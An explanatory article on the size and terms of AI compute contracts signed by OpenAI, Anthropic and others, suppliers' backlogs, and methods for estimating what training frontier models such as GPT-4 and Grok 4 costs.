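# Do AI compute purchases shrink over time? Infrastructure contracts and the cost of training

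## What is bought in a compute contract, and what would "shrinking" mean?

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs under multi-year contracts whose announced totals reach tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Purchases on this scale might be temporary, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys more processing each year and developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute. Whether purchases shrink depends partly on what the contracts cover and partly on which quantity one expects to shrink.

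### Units of compute

Engineers count calculations in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. According to the think tank IFP, a 1997 Pentium processor running at 9.2 million operations per second would have needed more than 66 billion years to train GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, and an iPhone 12 would have needed more than 60,000 years. The Pentium figure implies that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

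The capacity of a data centre is usually measured against the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, and calls the result H100-equivalents. At that rate, a single H100 would take about 300 years to train GPT-4, and 100,000 of them would take a little more than a day. Real runs take longer, because chips work below their peak and much of training needs slower, more precise arithmetic. The leading data centres of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The largest known data centre now has 1.5 million, according to the November figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

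Companies often announce deals in gigawatts of electric power instead. Anthropic described an expanded partnership with Google and Broadcom as "multiple gigawatts" of compute. A gigawatt would supply roughly a million US homes, but it is a loose measure of computing. Some companies count only the power that reaches the computing equipment, while others count the whole facility, which can draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. The amount of computing per gigawatt also depends on the chips, so two contracts for the same number of gigawatts, signed a few years apart, can provide very different amounts of compute. By Epoch AI's figures, an Nvidia H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, and the newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts for 2.53 times the computing. A gigawatt can therefore power about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1.2 million H100s.

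AI data centres are used to experiment on, train and deploy models, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. Researchers run experiments to find out what works, and a training run then produces the model. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. The same chips can often do all three. In its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic says it manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, calculated from the S-1 that serving customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

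The size of a contract is a poor guide to the cost of training a model, partly because a training run occupies hardware for only part of its useful life. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) therefore amortises the hardware. It multiplies the chip-hours of the final run by a depreciated hardware cost, adds 23% for networking, and then adds energy. As a check, it also prices runs at cloud rental rates. In a hypothetical case, if a $4 billion cluster lasts four years and one run fills it for three months, the run's share of the hardware cost, spread evenly over time, is $250 million.

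### Forms of contract

Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* lists reserved chip capacity, networking bandwidth and storage as what AI companies pay for in these partnerships. The companies are mostly not buying buildings. The buyer's obligations depend on the contract's legal form, which varies.

The simplest compute contract sets a minimum amount the customer must spend. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036, and must pay any shortfall under a "true-up" clause, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Its agreement with Google is similar. "We must pay Google the difference", Anthropic wrote in a draft seen by Reuters and reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Other contracts reserve a stated amount of capacity. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, sells most of its service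 through take-or-pay contracts, in which customers pay for the capacity whether or not they use it. These contracts last about five years on average, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. CoreWeave also offers pay-as-you-go access, but customer commitments brought in 98% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). The difference between the two kinds of contract matters when prices fall, because a dollar minimum can leave open how much computing the customer gets, while a reservation fixes that amount in advance.

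A buyer can also lease the chips themselves. Anthropic has five-year equipment leases with Broadcom for capacity built on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, with rent of about $161.2 billion before interest. Someone else then has to finance the hardware. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes one vehicle that bought TPUs, leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt, most of it guaranteed by Broadcom.

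Renting a whole data centre is a longer commitment, since a building outlasts several generations of chips. Cape Fear Advisors list a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus, which the operator, TeraWulf, will deliver in 2027 and 2028. CoreWeave, itself a tenant, has signed a 15-year lease in New Jersey that starts only when construction ends, with rent set as a percentage of the building cost. Anthropic is now combining contract types under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the property, power and operations and Anthropic leases the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

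Finally, there are chip supply agreements. Anthropic's deal with the chipmaker AMD has no fixed dollar commitment, but may exceed $20 billion if Anthropic takes all the initial capacity. Meta, which owns most of its data centres, buys large numbers of chips directly from Nvidia. Purchases like these are recorded as capital expenditure, a company's spending on long-lived assets, and may never appear as a contract with a headline value.

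### Headline value, annual payment and cash

Even in one of the simpler contracts, the total value, the yearly cost and the amount the buyer is committed to pay can differ widely. SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2026). At the full rate, that is about $15 billion a year, or $45 billion over three years. But either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, and Anthropic would then owe about $3.75 billion for those 90 days.

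The gap is wider across all of Anthropic's deals. Tom's Hardware put their headline value at $782–807 billion and estimated that the five with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Much of the capacity does not exist yet, and Anthropic pays for it as it becomes available. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that at the end of June the company still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

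Headline totals also depend on who calculates them. Reuters reported $518 billion in September from a confidential draft, and MarketWatch put the total at up to $807 billion in October. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that the two are not interchangeable, because the larger figure mixes commitments with potential spending under different terms. Anthropic did not include a total in its public filing.

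Suppliers report the same contracts as backlog, which is contracted revenue they have not yet earned. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had a backlog of $98.8 billion and quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion. It expected to earn 36% of the backlog within two years, 39% in the two years after that and the rest over the following three, or roughly $18 billion a year, then $19 billion, then $8 billion. CoreWeave (2026) reported that by the end of September its backlog, on a slightly wider definition, was $132.5 billion and its quarterly revenue was $3.7 billion.

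Customers can also pay before delivery. CoreWeave's customers have typically paid 15–25% of the contract value up front and the rest monthly, according to the engineer Glenn Lockwood. In November, the company expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months.

### Four meanings of "shrink"

The claim that compute purchases will shrink could mean any of these:

1. Fewer dollars per contract. This is the figure in the news, and the easiest to misread. A buyer that splits its next order among ten suppliers will sign smaller contracts even if it spends more.
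2. Fewer dollars per year in total, across every contract in force.
3. A smaller share of the buyer's revenue, or of the whole economy. The first bears on whether the buyer can afford its purchases, the second on how much of society's resources they absorb.
4. Fewer dollars per unit of computing, or per unit of capability (a model that can do a given task, say).

A company's compute purchases can grow in dollars and in the amount of computing bought while shrinking relative to its revenue. For example, a hypothetical company signs a five-year contract for $10 billion when its annual revenue is $1 billion. When that contract ends, it signs another five-year contract for $40 billion. By then, its annual revenue is $20 billion and a dollar buys twice as much computing.

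| | First contract | Second contract | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline value | $10bn | $40bn | 4 times as large |
| Average payment per year | $2bn | $8bn | 4 times as large |
| Annual revenue | $1bn | $20bn | 20 times as large |
| Yearly payment as a share of revenue | 200% | 40% | Down by four-fifths |
| Cost of a unit of computing (first contract = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | Down by half |
| Computing bought (first contract = 1) | 1 | 8 | 8 times as large |

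The company's purchases shrank sharply relative to its revenue, and each unit of computing costs half as much. But the contract and the yearly bill are both four times as large, so unless the economy has also quadrupled, the company uses a larger share of it than before. An investor worried about bankruptcy could correctly conclude that the purchases shrank, while an official planning the electricity grid could correctly conclude that they grew.

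### The spending identity

The dollar figures and the unit cost are tied together by arithmetic. Spending is the amount of compute bought divided by the amount each dollar buys, so:

growth of spending = growth of compute bought ÷ growth of price-performance

Price-performance here means computing capacity per dollar, and each growth figure is a multiple. The hypothetical company bought 8 times the compute at twice the price-performance, so it spent 4 times as much. Its spending would fall only if the amount of compute it buys grew more slowly than price-performance.

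Real data roughly fit this. In Epoch AI's latest figures, the compute used to train frontier language models (the most compute-intensive of their time) grows by a factor of 5 a year, and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Dividing the first by the second implies that training costs grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, close to Epoch's separate figure of 3.5. The match is partly luck, since the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price trend in 2023. Across the whole market, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, which implies that spending on them rises by about 70% a year after inflation.

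The price used has to match what the company is buying. Chip prices are suitable for a company that buys chips, but a rental contract also pays for buildings, power and the supplier's profit, so rents may not fall as fast as hardware costs.

### The argument for shrinking and the argument against

The argument for shrinking assumes a fixed level of capability. In early 2025, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, falls about threefold a year. If chips also deliver 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year, a result that costs $1 billion today would cost about $220 million next year and $50 million the year after. A company that commits to spending into the 2030s would then be paying for far more compute than it needs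 to get that result. Once nearly everyone has a good model for routine tasks, halving the compute needed to run it mostly just halves the bill.

Those who expect purchases to grow reply that buyers do not want a fixed level of capability. Better methods raise the performance a developer can expect from its largest training run, which makes a larger run more attractive. Cheaper AI can also take over work that employers now pay people to do. This leaves a lot of room for growth, since wages and other labour income make up about 60% of US GDP, while all spending on computing hardware makes up about 0.6%. On this view, buyers spend the savings on more compute and increase their total spending. Epoch AI takes this side, but accepts that the result would reverse if AI stopped opening up valuable new uses.

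Both arguments share the premise that unit costs are falling. They differ on how much more compute people will want as it gets cheaper, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. At the current rate of hardware improvement, total spending on AI chips would start to fall if the amount of compute sold grew by less than 49% a year. The amount sold is now growing by about 150% a year.

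## How large have compute contracts become?

By mid-November 2026, companies had signed about $1.57 trillion of contracts for AI computing power, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). This total counts each contract at face value, including sums that are only maximums. OpenAI accounts for $730.4 billion and Anthropic for $671.5 billion. Microsoft, which rents capacity as well as selling it, is third with $70.9 billion, and Meta is fourth with $65.2 billion.

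Seven years earlier, the sums were far smaller. When Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier in July 2019, the companies announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, not a price for computing.

The record for the largest single compute contract has stood since September 2025. The combined size of all contracts is still rising, mostly because of Anthropic. There is too little evidence to say whether the typical contract is growing.

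### The main contracts

Anthropic's terms below come from its prospectus, as reported by Tom's Hardware, and a newer Google figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). OpenAI has no public filing, so its figures come from suppliers and press reports. The German investor site AktienCheck collected them on 4 December in *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026). The yearly figure is the headline value divided by the term, except for SpaceX, where it is the monthly fee times twelve. A gigawatt-year is the use of one gigawatt of capacity for a year. A dash means the figure is missing or cannot be calculated.

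| Signed or first reported | Buyer | Supplier | Headline value | Term | GW | Per year | Per GW-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2019 | OpenAI | Microsoft | $1bn (investment) | – | – | – | – |
| 2025 | OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to $22.4bn (three contracts) | – | – | – | – |
| Sep 2025 | OpenAI | Oracle | About $300bn | About 5 years, from 2027 | 4.5 | $60bn | $13.3bn |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft | $250bn | – | – | – | – |
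| Nov 2025 | OpenAI | Amazon | $38bn, later raised to $138bn | – | – | – | – |
| Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Microsoft | $30bn, now at least $44.9bn | Nov 2026–May 2033 | Up to 1 at first | $7bn | – |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Cerebras | Over $20bn | To 2028 | – | – | – |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Google | At least $121bn | Apr 2026–Jul 2033 | – | $17bn | – |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110bn | May 2026–Apr 2036 | Up to 5 | $11bn | – |
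| Apr–Jun 2026 | Meta | CoreWeave | $21bn, on top of earlier orders | – | – | – | – |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | SpaceX | $45bn, now up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | – | $37bn | Over $12bn |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | Volta | $10bn | 6 years | 0.12–0.13 | $1.7bn | $12.5–13.8bn |
| By Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Broadcom | About $161.2bn (chip leases) | 5 years | – | $32bn | – |
| By Oct 2026 | Anthropic | Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | – | – | – |
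| By Oct 2026 | Anthropic | Lambda | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | – | – | – |
| By Oct 2026 | Anthropic | AMD | Over $20bn expected | From 2027 | – | – | – |
| Nov 2026 | Unnamed cloud company | Applied Digital | $5.4bn (building only) | 18 years | 0.15 | $0.3bn | $2.0bn |

In the headline values, "at least" means a minimum commitment and "up to" means a maximum. The 90-day exit from the SpaceX contract opens in early 2027.

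The table leaves out several deals that have a size in gigawatts but no price. OpenAI has a non-binding letter of intent with Nvidia for 10 GW, an agreement with Broadcom for 10 GW on unpublished terms, and a firm contract with AMD for 6 GW. Anthropic also expects to pay $125–150 billion for more of Google's TPU chips, delivered between 2028 and 2031, but has not committed to a fixed sum.

### Dollars per gigawatt-year

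OpenAI's contract with Oracle covers 4.5 GW for roughly five years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025). That gives:

$300bn ÷ 5 years ÷ 4.5 GW = $13.3bn per gigawatt-year

Anthropic's contract with Volta is one-thirtieth the size of Oracle's. Volta, a cloud startup, had launched only a week before the deal, according to *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic will pay it $10 billion over six years, or $1.67 billion a year. Reports differ on the capacity. The price is $13.8 billion per gigawatt-year if the capacity is 121 megawatts, or $12.5 billion if it is 133 megawatts, as Forkast reports. The second capacity figure is 10% higher, possibly because it counts the whole site's power instead of only the computing equipment's. Both prices are within about 6% of Oracle's.

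The SpaceX contract seems to be at least as expensive per gigawatt. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once it has all the capacity. How many gigawatts this covers is not public, but SpaceX expects to have 2.5–3 GW in total by the end of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). If Anthropic rented all of that, it would pay $12–15 billion per gigawatt-year. It presumably rents less, which would make the price per gigawatt higher.

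These are rough numbers, and Oracle's is probably too low because 4.5 GW is the final capacity and Oracle will bring the data centres online in stages. If the capacity builds up evenly over the first two years, OpenAI would get 18 gigawatt-years instead of 22.5, at $16.7 billion each.

Most of the price of a compute contract is for the equipment inside the data centre. Applied Digital, a data centre developer, leased 150 megawatts to a large cloud company in November for $5.4 billion over 18 years, according to UA.News' *Applied Digital signs $5.4 billion lease for 150 MW of AI capacity*. The tenant supplies the chips, so it pays only $2.0 billion per gigawatt-year, about 15% of Oracle's price. Lease prices also seem to be rising. In June, Applied Digital had leased 210 megawatts for about $5.2 billion over 15 years, or $1.65 billion per gigawatt-year. The sites differ, but the company said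 the November lease had higher pricing than its earlier ones.

For some contracts, dividing dollars by gigawatt-years does not give a meaningful price. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, for what InterCapital lists as up to 5 GW. That works out to $2.2 billion per gigawatt-year, roughly the rent for a data center building without chips. The figure is misleading because it divides the minimum spending by the maximum capacity.

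Going by two contracts, the price of a gigawatt-year was about the same in August 2026 as in September 2025. The price of computing probably fell, though, because a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, the newer Nvidia chips that Volta will install, should do more computing.

### The largest contract

No later compute contract has been larger than the one OpenAI signed with Oracle in September 2025. OpenAI committed $250 billion to Microsoft a month later. The Broadcom leases, the largest item in Anthropic's prospectus, are a little over half the size of the Oracle contract.

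Oracle's contract also seems to be the largest by yearly payment, at $60 billion, compared with $37 billion for SpaceX and $32 billion for Broadcom. Microsoft's yearly payment would be larger only if its contract lasted less than about four years. AktienCheck reports that OpenAI's cloud contracts last five to eight years, which would put Microsoft's at $31–50 billion a year.

This is weak evidence that contracts have peaked, because fifteen months is a short time and a single order could set a new record. Elon Musk said in November that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 GW from SpaceX. At Oracle's price, that would cost $133 billion a year and pass $300 billion in total after 27 months. However, Anthropic has announced no such order, and Musk has an interest in predicting one because he is the seller.

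The record contract size is also a poor measure of how much any one company is buying. Anthropic splits its orders among suppliers, partly to depend less on any one of them. Its contracts with the eight suppliers named in its prospectus are together worth more than twice OpenAI's contract with Oracle, but none of them is close to the record.

### The typical contract

In the table, the median contract was worth $38 billion in 2025, when there were only five, and $43 billion in 2026, when there were ten. These medians use the values first reported, leave out Applied Digital's lease, and treat later increases as part of the original contract. CoreWeave also signed a $6 billion contract in 2026 with the trading firm Jane Street, according to Primary Ignition's *CoreWeave’s Revenue Backlog of $104B Drives a 14% Stock Surge* (2026), and one with Anthropic that Cape Fear Advisors put at a reported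 $6.8 billion. Adding those two cuts the 2026 median to $31 billion. Small contracts often go unreported, so the true median could be far lower in both years.

It is more informative to follow the same buyer and supplier over time:

- OpenAI's contract with Amazon went from $38 billion to $138 billion.
- Anthropic's contract with SpaceX went from $1.25 billion a month in May to $3.1 billion a month in the autumn, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).
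- Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft was $30 billion when Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reported it in November 2025. It was $31.4 billion in a draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026, and $44.9 billion in the public version a month later.
- Anthropic's commitment to Google rose from $111.1 billion to $114.5 billion and then $121 billion, all within about six weeks.

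The amounts for Amazon and Broadcom did not change over the same weeks, and none of these contracts shrank. Established suppliers have therefore tended to get larger orders. Buyers are also signing new suppliers, some for much smaller amounts, which lowers the median.

### Why the totals for Anthropic differ

Between September and November 2026, journalists and Anthropic itself published totals for its compute deals that ranged from $517 billion to $900.9 billion.

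| Date (2026) | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | $517bn | Deals since October 2025, for 14.8 GW |
| 29 September | At least $518bn | Spending over about ten years, from a confidential draft |
| 20 October | Over $600bn | A later draft, with up to $150bn more under negotiation |
| Late October | $542–567bn | $417bn of agreements, plus the extra TPU capacity |
| Late October | $782–807bn | Every deal named in the public prospectus, including ceilings and estimates |
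| 2 November | $895.4bn | Anthropic's own total, through 2045 |
| 10 November | $900.9bn | The same, updated |

The $517 billion and $518 billion figures nearly match but come from different sources. A journalist compiled the first for The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, while Reuters took the second from the company's draft. The gigawatt figures come from ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of The Information's article, which adds that Anthropic had reserved another 1–2 GW earlier.

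Much of the rise from September to October came from new and larger contracts. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) gives Reuters' breakdown of the September total: $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. Those add up to $498 billion, leaving about $20 billion for all other suppliers. By late October, the SpaceX, Microsoft and Google contracts had grown by a combined $53 billion. The Nscale and Lambda contracts, which at their present size could not have fit in the September total, added $86 billion. Adding both increases to the $498 billion gives $637 billion, which is consistent with the "over $600 billion" that the Wall Street Journal found in the later draft, as relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026).

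The total rises to $782–807 billion mostly because of a broader definition, which also counts AMD's $20 billion and the $125–150 billion of extra TPU capacity, though neither has a fixed price. Fortune's total, which UA.News relayed, also includes the TPU capacity but starts from a smaller set of agreements.

Anthropic's own total of $900.9 billion excludes deals without fixed prices, which Anthropic estimates at $150–175 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Including them would bring the total to about $1.05–1.08 trillion. The $900.9 billion figure is larger than the journalists' totals because it includes more leases and covers a longer period. About half of it, $451.2 billion, is for leases that Anthropic had signed by the end of September but had not yet started. About $320 billion is for other obligations at that date, nearly all of them purchase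 commitments. The remaining $130 billion or so includes any commitments Anthropic signed later.

AIStockWire's lower figure of $671.5 billion excludes data centre leases because a tenant often resells leased space as cloud computing, so the same money could be counted twice. This figure is the better measure of how much computing Anthropic is buying. The $900.9 billion figure better reflects how much Anthropic may have to pay, though some of the leases depend on conditions such as the landlord getting permits or financing.

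Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments is spread over the years to 2045. It owes $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027 and expects to incur a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, then about $30 billion a year until 2045. Anthropic has not yet signed most of the contracts it would need for the 2030s, so the drop after 2030 is not a forecast of lower spending.

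These payments can also be used to check the gigawatt figures in the news. At Oracle's price, $117 billion a year would rent about 9 GW. 22V Research (2026) estimated from Anthropic's deals that the company could grow from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to over 30 GW by the end of the decade. Part of the gap is probably that Anthropic's capacity is cheaper than OpenAI's, because Google's and Amazon's own chips may cost less to rent than Nvidia's. Another part is probably gigawatts that are not yet in firm contracts, since the extra TPU capacity is outside the total.

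### The sum under contract

Anthropic's commitments have also grown quickly when measured consistently. Its minimum purchase commitments, which exclude leases such as Broadcom's, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026 and $313.8 billion in September.

OpenAI's total has grown much more slowly. Its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave, plus its first with Amazon, already came to $610 billion in November 2025. Another $100 billion with Amazon and $20 billion with Cerebras have since raised that by about 20%. AktienCheck's total for 4 December is about the same as AIStockWire's three weeks earlier. Most of the past year's growth in the sum therefore comes from one buyer, Anthropic.

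The total headline value of contracts is a flawed test of whether purchases are shrinking. Each contract counts at full value until it is cancelled or expires, so the total keeps rising even if new orders slow sharply. Suppliers' backlog is a stricter measure because deliveries reduce it, so it would fall if deliveries exceeded new orders.

### Suppliers' backlog

| Supplier | Earlier backlog | Latest backlog | Multiple |
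|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud business | $200bn (Sep 2025) | $578bn | 2.9 |
| Google Cloud | $157.7bn (Sep 2025) | $560.8bn | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | $625bn (Dec 2025) | $677bn | 1.1 |
| Oracle | $523bn (late 2025) | $664bn | 1.3 |
| CoreWeave | $104.2bn (Jun 2026) | $132.5bn | 1.3 |

The latest figures for the first three come from Sean's *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (2026). The earlier ones come from ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending hit $102.6 billion in Q3 2025* (2025) and Sky News Arabia's *ما مدى واقعية تراكم طلبات بـ1.6 تريليون دولار في مجال الـAI؟*. CoreWeave's figures come from Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Climbs 8% After-Hours* (2026).

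The companies measure backlog differently. Microsoft's covers all its commercial business, including ordinary software. It has an average of 2.3 years left to run, compared with 6.1 years for Amazon's, so Microsoft's backlog will turn into revenue much sooner on average.

Backlog is still rising, but growth slowed in the most recent quarter. The four largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle) had a little over $1.6 trillion in backlog at the start of 2026. The investment bank Jefferies put the major cloud companies' backlog at $2.34 trillion by the end of June, according to Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* (2026). The four companies' latest figures total $2.48 trillion, so backlog grew about 46% in the first half of the year and has grown 6% since.

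I would not read too much into one quarter, because a single contract can add $100 billion or more. Some new orders also went to other companies. CoreWeave's backlog grew by 27% in the same three months, and the four companies' figures exclude SpaceX's contract and Broadcom's leases.

OpenAI and Anthropic account for a large part of the backlog. Jefferies estimates their combined share at 45–50% for Amazon, 40% for Google and 30–40% for Microsoft. OpenAI alone could account for as much as 45% of Oracle's backlog. Applying those shares to the latest figures gives about $1.0–1.1 trillion, or 40–44% of the four companies' backlog. Adding up the two buyers' contracts with the four companies gives a similar total of $964 billion.

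Most of that money has not yet been paid. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for only about 6% of the revenue of Amazon's cloud business, by Jefferies' estimate, but nearly half of its backlog. Their share of revenue was higher at Microsoft's Azure (25%) and Google Cloud Platform (45%).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. Adding up the chipmakers' sales forecasts could then overstate demand, even if each forecast looks reasonable by itself.

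## What does it cost to train a frontier model?

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, had the most expensive training run with a public cost estimate, at about $500 million. At least one developer has probably spent more than $1 billion on a run since then, but the leading companies no longer publish enough to confirm it. OpenAI will pay Oracle more than $1 billion in an average week of their contract, so the cost of one run is a poor guide to how much compute a developer will buy.

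### The cost model

Developers rarely state what a run cost, so researchers work it out from the hardware. The most detailed method comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, by a team at Epoch AI and Stanford. Chips lose value as better ones appear. The team therefore charges a run for the value its chips lose while it lasts, plus electricity. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the price of an installed chip. The researchers take the earliest known price of the chip, multiply it by about 1.5–1.7 to cover the rest of the server, and multiply again by 1.23 for the network that links the servers.
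2. Reduce that price for age. They assume that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve, so after one year it is worth 72% of its original price and after two years 52%.
3. Charge the run for the value lost during it. At this rate of depreciation, a year of use costs about 32% of what the chip was worth at the start, and an hour costs 1/8,760 of that. The researchers multiply the hourly cost by the run's chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours each one runs).
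4. Add energy. This is the chip-hours times the rated power of a chip and its share of the server, adjusted for average power use and for cooling, times the industrial price of electricity.

In symbols, the third step is:

hardware cost = value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10

Chips improve by 0.14 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) a year, which gives a yearly depreciation rate of 0.14 × ln 10, or about 0.32. This rate replaces a fixed useful life and has roughly the same effect as writing the chips off over three years.

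Google's training runs are harder to price because it had never sold its TPU chips when the researchers made their estimates. The researchers put the cost to Google at about $5,000 per chip, between an estimate of the manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. As a result, Gemini 1.0 Ultra appears cheaper than GPT-4, at $30 million compared with $40 million, although it used more than twice as much compute.

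### GPT-4, step by step

The researchers estimate that OpenAI's hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, and that training ended in August 2022. The table below reconstructs the cost of the run from those figures and the price of Nvidia's A100 chip, assuming a three-month run, a rated power of 0.8 kW for each chip and its share of the server, and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
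|---|---|---|
| Installed price per chip | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Number of chips | $800M ÷ $30,600 | About 26,000 |
| Value per chip at the start, after 1.75 years | $30,600 ÷ 10^(0.14 × 1.75) | $17,400 |
| Share of value lost in three months | 0.25 × 0.32 | 8% |
| Hardware cost | 26,000 × $17,400 × 8% | $36–37M |
| Energy cost | 57M chip-hours × 0.8 kW × 0.75 × 1.1 × $0.08 | $3M |
| Total | | About $40M |

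The total matches the published estimate and is consistent with the amount of computing. To perform 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 57 million chip-hours, the A100s would have needed to run at about a third of their peak speed, which is realistic for a large run.

The $40 million is a rough figure. The researchers say the true cost of a run on Nvidia chips could be 0.3 to 4 times their estimate. They found only two models with independent records of both cost and computing, and their method underestimated the cost of both. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, its 2022 imitation of GPT-3, implies a cost of $1.98 million, while the method gives $700,000. Project records for BLOOM, an open model from the same year, imply about $1.2 million for the final run, while the method gives $800,000–900,000.

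### Rental prices and full development cost

A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by what a cloud company charges to rent a chip for an hour. On average, its estimates are about twice those of the depreciation method. Rent is the actual cost for a company that rents its chips, but public rental prices probably overstate what large developers pay, since they own their chips or negotiate private rates.

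The two methods give the same cost for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, which comes to $490 million at about $2 an hour. Depreciation plus the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity also comes to $490 million.

If the chip-hours are unknown, one can start from the number of calculations, as Denain and Wu (2026) do in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*:

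cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training, so this input alone can change the result by a factor of more than two. Epoch AI puts the Grok 4 run at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To do that in 246 million chip-hours, the H100s would have had to run at 57% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is above that range. Either xAI did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the estimates is off. Both estimates rest largely on vague public statements from xAI.

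The researchers' third method covers the whole development of a model, including experiments, failed attempts and staff. They assume that total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2, and they estimate pay from the list of contributors. They applied this method to only four models, one of which was GPT-4:

| What the figure covers | Estimated cost for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
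| Final run, by depreciation and energy | $40M |
| Final run at cloud rents, if twice as high | $80M |
| Hardware use over the whole development | $90M |
| Whole development, including staff | $140–190M |
| Buying the hardware outright | $800M |

The range for total development cost assumes that hardware made up 47–64% of the total, as it did across the four models. Staff, including their equity, made up 29–49%. These figures help explain why public statements about GPT-4's cost differ. OpenAI's Sam Altman put it at "more than" $100 million, according to Fortune (2024), but he may have been counting more than the final run. None of these methods includes the cost of the data centre building or of acquiring training data.

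### How fast the cost has grown

The cost of training a frontier model grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9, according to the latest version of *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. The sample is 41 models released by the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. The estimate does not cover cheaper models from companies that follow the leaders, such as China's DeepSeek. In June 2024, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reported the same rate with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. A 95% interval would be wider than a 90% interval even with identical data.

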